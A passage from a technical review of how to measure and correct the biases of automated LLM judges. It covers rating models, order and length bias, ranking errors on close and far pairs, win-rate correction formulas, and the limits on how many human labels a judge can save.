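Here θ is the answer's quality, α is how sharply ratings respond to quality, and βₖ is the quality at which a rating of k or higher becomes more likely than not. Choi and colleagues have a judge rate the same answers using its original prompt and three slightly altered versions, with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. They check whether the estimates of quality are precise and whether the changes to the prompt affect them.

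That check needs no human labels, but θ is only whatever the judge's ratings consistently follow. A judge that always rewarded length could pass, so Choi and colleagues compare passing judges' ratings with human ratings. They also advise against comparing α between judges, because one judge may use the whole scale and another only the top half.

Cong and colleagues fitted a simpler related model, the many-facet Rasch model, to ratings of news summaries. It has no slope, so it treats all raters as equally sensitive. If a judge became less sensitive, the only sign would be larger differences between its ratings and the model's predictions. Those differences can still suggest where sensitivity is lower. Cong and colleagues called a rating task hard for a group if its differences were above that group's median. Checking a summary's factual consistency with the article was hard for the automated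 judges in 75% of cases and for people in 51%. Rating coherence was hard for the automated judges in 35% of cases and for people in 57%.

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) combines human and automated verdicts on pairs of answers when the better answer is unknown. Its Bayesian model starts with rough assumptions about each judge and updates them with every verdict. For each pair, it gives the probability that each answer is better and the probability that they tie. It also estimates each automated judge's order bias and each person's pattern of errors, such as calling ties too often.

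| Model | What it estimates | Data it needs | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Quality of each answer; slope and rating thresholds for each prompt version | Ratings of the same answers under several versions of a prompt | One kind of quality, which small changes to the prompt don't affect |
| Cong and colleagues | Quality of each summary; strictness of each rater and criterion | Ratings of the same summaries by many raters | All raters are equally sensitive |
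| Zhang and colleagues | Preference and chance of a tie for each pair; human error patterns; order bias of each automated judge | Human votes that allow ties; automated verdicts in both orders | People usually report the true verdict; judges don't change; order is the automated judges' only bias |
| *OSCAR* | Score of each system; slope and order, length and family biases of each judge | Verdicts from several judges on many pairs, with the order recorded | All judges perceive the same quality, and each system has one score for all prompts |

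Only *OSCAR* estimates a separate slope for each judge from pairwise verdicts, so it is the closest match for an analyst who suspects that a judge has lost sensitivity. The model of Zhang and colleagues is suited instead to identifying which pairs are truly ambiguous. It assumes that judges stay the same over time, so an analyst would have to fit it separately to old and new verdicts to detect a change.

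None of these models can determine whose idea of quality is right. Zhang and colleagues tested theirs on the news summaries that experts and crowdworkers had rated so differently, predicting each person's verdicts from everyone else's. Using only human verdicts, it correctly predicted 44% of the experts' verdicts and 69% of the crowdworkers'. Adding GPT-4o-mini's verdicts moved the estimated "truth" towards the experts, raising their figure to 65% and lowering the crowdworkers' to 42%.

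### When the better answer is unknown

For most chatbot answers, the analyst has to rely on human votes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) treats votes as the truth in comparisons between Alpaca-13B and its rivals. It calculates how often a judge agreed with people when they preferred Alpaca-13B and when they preferred the rival. Sorting the pairs by system would make c measure a bias for or against Alpaca-13B. To measure order bias, the analyst has to sort the pairs by position instead.

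Errors in people's votes lower a judge's measured d′. If people are right on 84% of pairs, judge one's measured d′ would be 0.60 instead of 0.98, and judge two's would be 0.49 instead of 0.74. If people's errors are independent of the judge's, the analyst can correct for this by dividing H − F by 2p − 1, where p is people's accuracy, and leaving H + F unchanged.

An analyst can avoid human votes by constructing pairs, for example by deleting a requirement from a good answer or putting a fault into a working program. Usami and colleagues wrote 96 small programming tasks, each with a correct program, a differently written equivalent and a faulty version, and checked every program on every permitted input. Three newer judges called a tie on all the equivalent pairs. With the ordinary prompt, Qwen3.8 preferred the correct program to the faulty one in 96% of calls, and gpt-oss-120b in all of them.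 The programs were simple, however, and a judge that spots a planted fault may still miss subtler differences between two strong answers. Constructed pairs are therefore better for detecting a change in a judge than for predicting its accuracy on real pairs.

Without any human labels, a judge's verdicts on each pair in both orders are enough to estimate its order bias and how strongly it prefers one answer once order is set aside. That preference could be for quality, length or any other property that stays with an answer when the two swap places, so the scarce human votes are best kept for finding out which. *DIAL* (2026) takes this approach, estimating order effects separately and then using a limited number of human comparisons to relate the judges' corrected preferences to people's.

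## Deciding whether the disagreement changes the result, and what to do about it

Before changing anything, an analyst should check whether the automated judge's verdicts and human votes on the same pairs produce the same winner or ranking. The agreement rate alone is not enough to determine this, because an automated judge can disagree with people on many pairs and still rank the systems in the same order, or agree with them on most pairs and still name the wrong winner.

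### How errors on close and far pairs affect a ranking

Brocai and Becker argue that disagreement on close pairs does little harm to a ranking. In the Bradley–Terry model, the right verdict is 20 times as likely as the wrong one when the gap between two systems is 3 on the logistic scale, but only 1.1 times as likely when the gap is 0.1. Some wrong verdicts on close pairs are therefore expected, and if they are random, they average out over many comparisons. Errors on pairs with a large gap tend to push a system's score in one direction, which squeezes the estimated scores together and makes the ranking less accurate.

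The likelihoods don't fully explain why errors on close pairs do less damage. If every pair of systems is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks the systems by their total wins, and a wrong verdict moves one win from the better system to the worse one, however large the gap in quality. The damage depends on whether the errors cancel. Suppose there are five systems, A to E in order of quality, and each pair is compared once. One judge reverses the four pairs of neighbours (A–B, B–C, C–D and D–E), and another reverses four pairs that are further apart (A–D, A–E, B–D and B–E).

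| System | Wins with no errors | Wins with neighbours reversed | Wins with distant pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Both judges are right on six of the ten pairs, but the first produces nearly the right order, while the second puts D first and B last. The first judge's errors are on close pairs and can cancel, as when C loses a win to D but gains one from B. They don't cancel at the top of the ranking, because A has no better neighbour to gain a win from, so the first judge can't separate A from B.

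Brocai and Becker ran a larger simulation of this kind. They drew human verdicts from the Bradley–Terry model and created judges that each matched exactly 60% of them and differed only in which pairs they disagreed on. The judges' rankings became much less accurate as the disagreements moved from close pairs to pairs that were far apart. The judges differed less when overall agreement was higher and when they guessed on close pairs instead of reversing the human verdict.

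They then looked at real judges on the school readings and student essays they had used to measure order consistency by gap. For each judge, they calculated how closely its ranking of the texts matched the human ranking and tested which simpler measures predicted that accuracy.

| Measure | Correlation with ranking accuracy |
|---|---|
| Order consistency on far pairs | 0.90 |
| Order consistency on all pairs | 0.56 |
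| Order consistency on close pairs | 0.25 |
| Share of inconsistent pairs favouring the first text | 0.13 |
| Share of triples with conflicting verdicts | −0.61 |

A triple has conflicting verdicts if, for example, the judge ties A with B and B with C but prefers A to C. Of the five measures tested, only consistency on far pairs was a statistically significant predictor of accuracy after correction for multiple tests. It also correlated with accuracy within each set of texts, at about 0.81 for the readings and 0.99 for the essays.

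Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict in both orders on only 22% of the reading pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, but their rankings were about equally accurate, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69 with the human ranking. GPT-5.4-mini was about as consistent as nano, at 80%, but its ranking was much more accurate, with a correlation of 0.83.

The analysis has only 12 data points, from six judges on two sets of texts, so it can't rule out that overall consistency and conflicting triples are moderately useful predictors. Consistency on far pairs also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a judge that always picked the longer text would be perfectly consistent. An analyst with human votes should use them to check accuracy on far pairs directly.

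### Uses that depend on close pairs

The argument works best for a ranking of many items that vary widely in quality. A leaderboard of the best current systems may have few pairs that are far apart in quality, and its readers often care most about which system ranks first. Brocai and Becker acknowledge that close pairs matter more in this case.

The argument also depends on errors having no consistent direction. If a bias adds the same amount to one system's score in every comparison, that system overtakes every rival whose lead is smaller than the bias. Xu and colleagues prove that no number of comparisons removes this error.

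Xu and colleagues tested how a judge's preference for elaboration affects its ability to find the best five answers in sets of 30. They varied the answers' elaboration independently of quality. Using raw verdicts, Llama-3.1-8B found half of the best five on average, and more comparisons didn't help. Correcting for elaboration raised this to 82%. Across five biased judges, a majority vote over both answer orders left the average at 61%, because swapping the order doesn't correct a preference for elaboration. Seven stronger judges, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1, found all five without correction, but Xu and colleagues tested each on only one to three sets.

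Close pairs matter less when choosing the better of two answers for immediate use, because a wrong choice loses only the gap between them. The expected loss is the gap multiplied by the chance of a wrong choice. For an unbiased judge, with gaps and losses measured in noise units, the expected loss is 0 at a gap of 0, 0.15 at a gap of 0.5, 0.16 at a gap of 1, and 0.05 at a gap of 2. It is largest for pairs with medium gaps.

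Using the verdicts as training data is riskier because a model trained on thousands of them picks up whatever they have in common. Random errors on close pairs mostly weaken the training signal, but if the judge decides those pairs by length, the model learns to write longer answers. Discarding pairs whose verdict changes when the answers are swapped removes many of the close ones, but it keeps those on which the judge consistently chose the longer answer.

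### Five judges and 4,000 human votes

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, by Sangdo Han and Moonsoo Kim, tests whether low agreement on individual pairs changes system rankings. Han and Kim took 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles covering 33 pairings of nine systems, with votes cast between April and July 2025, and kept only votes that picked a winner. They had five automated judges compare the same answers in both orders, and counted a judge's verdict as a tie if it changed with the order.

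Before collecting the verdicts, they predicted that the judges would agree poorly with individual votes but rank the systems much as people did. Agreement with individual votes was indeed poor, with a median kappa of 0.22, but the rankings matched less closely than predicted. Kendall's τ between a judge's ranking and the human one ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, with a median of 0.67, below the threshold of 0.8.

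| Judge | Kappa with human votes | τ with human ranking | Winners that matched the human winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 7 of 14 |

A τ of 0.89 means the judge put 34 of the 36 pairs of systems in the same order as the human votes did. A τ of 0.67 means 30, and 0.17 means 21. The last column covers the 23 pairings in which human votes clearly favoured one system, and counts only those in which the judge's win rate also differed significantly from 50%.

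The kappas would probably have been higher if Han and Kim had dropped the judges' ties, which made up 12–22% of verdicts and always counted as disagreements. Each battle has only one voter, so noise in the votes also lowers the kappas. But neither effect explains why judges compared against the same votes produced such different rankings.

Part of the explanation is that the judges favoured different companies' systems. Opus scored Anthropic's systems 10 percentage points higher than voters did, and Flash-Lite scored Google's 16 points higher. Haiku scored Anthropic's systems 10 points lower than voters did, while Luna, an OpenAI model, scored Anthropic's systems 25 points higher. Voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine systems, but the Opus and Sonnet judges both ranked it fourth. The study can't show whether the voters or the judges were right, because Arena votes measure what visitors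 like, and a stronger judge may give more weight to correctness.

#### What a second judge added

People without human labels often check a result by repeating the comparison with a judge from another company. Han and Kim tested this with the three cheapest judges. On average, 80% of the winners named by a single judge matched the human winner, compared with 90% when two judges had to agree.

Almost all of that gain came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Haiku and Flash-Lite each picked the winner humans chose in 22 of 23 pairings, and both got the same one wrong, so combining them changed nothing. When Luna was combined with either of them and only shared winners counted, seven of the eight shared winners were right, but the other 15 pairings had no result. A majority vote of all five judges had a τ of 0.78, worse than Haiku or Flash-Lite alone.

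A second judge can therefore expose an unreliable one, but agreement between two judges doesn't show that they are right. On battles where none of the three cheap judges called a tie, all three disagreed with the voter 15.8% of the time, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. Shared bias would produce this pattern, but so would careless votes, because good judges would all disagree with a poor vote.

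#### Why more verdicts did not help

When Han and Kim resampled up to 100 verdicts per pairing, Opus and Luna often failed to pick the same winner as the human judges, and Sonnet failed in 6 of the 23 pairings. Where a judge failed, its overall win rate was either on the wrong side of 50% or too close to 50% for that many verdicts to identify the winner reliably. More verdicts could help only in the second case.

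Luna's result may not apply to the model in general, because Han and Kim ran it with reasoning turned off. The rankings also can't distinguish bias from chance, because with only nine systems, random errors at each judge's actual rate could have produced rankings as poor as the ones observed. The evidence for bias comes from the judges' preferences for particular companies' systems.

### The number of comparisons needed

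Random errors average out, but slowly. To tell a true win rate w from 50%, the number of comparisons needed is about

n = 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (w − 0.5)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 49 |
| 60% | 196 |
| 55% | 784 |
| 52% | 4,900 |

Halving the lead quadruples the number of comparisons needed. These figures assume no ties and a different prompt for each comparison, because repeated verdicts on the same prompt add less information.

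A judge's errors increase the number of comparisons needed. Suppose people prefer system A on 55% of prompts, and the judge matches the human preference 75% of the time, whichever system people prefer. The judge's win rate for A is then 0.55 × 0.75 + 0.45 × 0.25 = 52.5%, so the analyst needs about 3,100 comparisons instead of 784.

If the judge's errors favour one system, more comparisons can make it more likely to pick the wrong winner. Suppose people prefer A 55% of the time, and the judge agrees with them 75% of the time when they prefer A and 85% when they prefer B. A's win rate according to the judge is then 0.55 × 0.75 + 0.45 × 0.15 = 48%. With 100 verdicts the result would probably be inconclusive, but with 4,900 the judge would probably name B as the clear winner.

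A consistent judge with a small bias can identify the better system more reliably than a noisy, unbiased one. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, compared automatic metrics with human ratings of translation systems, treating the human ratings as unbiased but noisy and the metrics as biased but consistent. On average, BERTScore identified the better of two systems as accurately as 600 human ratings per system. Detecting a difference of 1 point on a 100-point scale would have taken at least 10,000 human ratings, even if raters never contradicted themselves, because translations by the same system vary in quality. The top five Chinese–English systems in 2019 were within 3 points of one another.

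The advantage disappears when the bias is large. For summaries, Wei and Jia found that ROUGE scored the worse system higher in about 30% of pairs, compared with 7% for the human evaluation, and nearly all of ROUGE's errors came from bias. An analyst therefore needs some human labels to measure a steady judge's bias before relying on it.

### Correcting a win rate

If the analyst knows how often the judge makes each kind of error, the win rate can be corrected. Let θ be the share of prompts on which people prefer system A, and p the share on which the judge does. Let q₁ be how often the judge picks A when people prefer A, and q₀ how often it picks B when people prefer B. Then

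p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose the judge picks each system half the time, so p is 0.50, and human labels give a q₁ of 0.75 and a q₀ of 0.70. System A's corrected win rate is 0.20 / 0.45, or 44%, so System B is ahead. The judge had them tied because its mistakes slightly favour A.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends this correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The paper tests the correction on Chatbot Arena votes for six models, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a random tenth of the pairs as the labelled sample. The correction reduced the average error in every model's win rate, but the 95% confidence intervals spanned 18 to 27 percentage points, too wide to separate closely matched systems.

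The intervals are wide because the formula divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which magnifies any error in the estimated rates. In the example above, with 100 human labels for each kind of pair and unlimited verdicts from the judge, the corrected win rate has a margin of error of 14 points. Estimating the win rate directly from 200 human votes, without the automated judge, would give a margin of 7 points.

When q₀ and q₁ are equal, the formula beats using the same labels directly only if both rates are above about 85%, and at that level only for win rates near 50%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and none met the paper's condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 was close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, which is easier for judges.

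### Error rates from other outputs

Both q₁ and q₀ depend on the outputs, so measuring them once and reusing them is unreliable, even though it would save money on human labels. Both rates fall towards 50% as quality gaps narrow, and a bias towards longer answers changes them whenever a system starts to write more or less.

An analyst who reuses rates of 0.75 and 0.70 from an earlier pair of systems can name the wrong winner if the true rates for the new pair are 0.65 and 0.70. If the judge's win rate for A is again 50%, the true rates give A a corrected win rate of 0.20 / 0.35, or 57%, while the old rates still give 44%.

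For a given p, the winner depends only on the difference between q₁ and q₀. System A is ahead if p is above (1 + q₁ − q₀)/2, which is 52.5% with the old rates and 47.5% with the new ones. If both rates fall equally because the pairs have become closer, using the old rates gives the wrong size for the lead but the right winner. A change in bias that affects one system more than the other is a greater danger because it can change the winner.

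Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. Two judges marked individual answers to biology questions as right or wrong, and Fiedler used their marks to compare two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates were:

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
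|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −13 points | −17 to −8 |
| One set of error rates for both models | −33 points | −49 to −19 |
| Separate error rates for each model | −0.2 points | −64 to +53 |
| Separate labels, difference method | +15 points | +6 to +24 |

Using the same rates for Gemma and Qwen made the error much worse. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with q₀ + q₁ − 1 at only 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. Using separate rates removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval was too wide to use.

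The difference method, known as prediction-powered inference, starts with the judge's score on all the outputs and adds the average difference between human and judge verdicts on a labelled sample. Suppose the judge prefers A on 50% of all pairs, while on the labelled pairs people prefer A 44% of the time and the judge prefers it 51% of the time. The corrected win rate is 50 + (44 − 51) = 43%. Fiedler used a refined version that gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are uninformative. This version correctly put Gemma ahead here but overstated its lead.

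Fiedler recommends checking whether q₀ + q₁ − 1 differs between the systems before sharing rates between them. The check clearly detected a difference on the biology questions. It found no significant difference on the mathematics questions, where the models were only 0.3 points apart, but the shared rates still put Qwen 9 points ahead, with an interval of 3 to 16. Passing the check therefore isn't enough to justify sharing rates when the systems are close.

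*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that the difference method becomes biased if people prefer A more often in the labelled sample than in the rest of the test set. The formula with q₁ and q₀ still works in that case, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both. Labelling a random sample of the pairs under test meets the requirements of both methods. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers another estimation method, which allows a judge's error rates to differ between groups of outputs.

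### How many human labels a judge can save

A high agreement rate doesn't remove the need for labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that a judge with 85% agreement can misstate a system's win rate by up to 15 points in either direction. The errors could lower one system's win rate and raise another's, so 85% agreement alone guarantees the right order only when the systems are more than 30 points apart. For systems that differ by a point or two, agreement would have to be above 99%.

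A judge that is weaker than the systems it compares can reverse their ranking. Suppose a judge marks answers to yes-or-no questions by comparing them with its own, and it answers 80% of the questions correctly. Two systems answer all of those correctly, plus some that the judge gets wrong, for true scores of 90% and 95%. The judge marks the extra right answers as wrong and the systems' wrong answers as right, so it gives the first system 90% and the second 85%.

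Combining many automated verdicts with a random sample of human labels removes this bias, but Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how many labels it can save. If r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, then any unbiased method can at best make the labels worth

1 / (1 − r²)

times their number, however many automated verdicts there are. When the judge's agreement with the labels is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated system's own score, r² can't exceed 0.5. The judge then at most doubles the value of the labels, so 500 labels could do the work of 1,000, but not of 1,001.

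That condition suits a new system that answers questions better than its judge, but not a contest between two evenly matched systems, because each has a win rate of 50% and any useful judge has a higher agreement rate than that. The formula with r still applies. If the judge's errors don't favour either system, r is twice the agreement rate minus 1, with ties excluded. At 85% agreement, adding the judge makes 1,000 human labels equivalent to at most about 1,960. At 70% the maximum is 1,190, and at 60% it is only 1,040. The judge therefore barely reduces the number of human labels needed for close pairs, which need the most.

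Dorner and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts never doubled the value of the labels for any of the six models in Zheng and colleagues' data. On a multiple-choice test, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged a much weaker one. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated system could save up to a factor of four. Such a judge is most likely when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. The limit also assumes that the analyst picks the pairs to label at random. Sampling more heavily from some groups of pairs might save more, but their tests suggest that the gain rarely exceeds a factor of two with the best systems.

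### Choosing a remedy

If the cause is a smaller quality gap, the analyst can collect more pairs or choose prompts that separate the systems better. Prompts that raise the true win rate from 52% to 60% reduce the number of comparisons needed from 4,900 to 196. Brocai and Becker advise choosing prompts for the spread of answers they produce, not for their difficulty. The analyst should choose them using human votes or known answers on other systems, because choosing the prompts on which the automated judge reports the largest differences would favour those that trigger its biases. The resulting win rate applies only to the chosen prompts, and the systems may be closer on everyday ones.

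Sometimes the right conclusion is a tie, but failing to find a difference isn't enough to establish a tie. With 200 comparisons and a win rate of 51%, the 95% interval runs from 44% to 58%, so either system could have a useful lead. The analyst should decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, for example anything between 45% and 55%, and report a tie only if the whole interval falls inside that range. With 1,000 comparisons, a win rate of 51% would count as a tie, since the interval is 48% to 54%. If the verdicts come from an automated judge, the interval has to be for the corrected win rate.

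A judge that has lost sensitivity needs replacing or retraining on answers from current systems. Training on such answers helped Singh and colleagues' judges. The new judge then needs its own comparison with human votes. Han and Kim's results show that a larger model isn't automatically better at matching human voters.

When a judge can't tell whether an answer is right, giving it criteria it can check may work better than just asking it to pick the better answer. The judge can run a program's tests, look up a citation, or mark each requirement separately. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys automated judges that reach their verdicts through such checks. The criteria have to be fine enough to separate good answers, because two answers that pass every check will tie.

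| Diagnosis | Main evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The systems have converged, but a small lead still matters | Agreement at each gap is steady, and more pairs are close | More pairs, or prompts that spread the systems apart |
| The systems have converged, and the remaining lead is too small to matter | The whole interval for the corrected win rate lies within a range set in advance | Report a tie |
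| Human votes have become noisier | Current voters agree with one another less often on old pairs | Fresh human labels, with clearer instructions and several votes per pair |
| The judge has become less sensitive | Its accuracy is lower at the same gap, after allowing for order and length | A stronger judge, or one retrained on current answers |
| The judge can't verify the answers | Its errors are concentrated on problems it can't solve | Checkable criteria, or a stronger judge |
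| Order decides close pairs | Changed verdicts mostly favour one position | Equal numbers of verdicts in both orders, with scores averaged where possible |
| Length, style or authorship decides close pairs | The judge favours that feature more than people do at the same gap | Fresh human labels for the systems under test, to correct the win rate or choose another judge |
| People want different things | Each group of voters agrees internally, but the groups disagree with one another | Fresh human labels from the intended users, and a separate ranking for each group |
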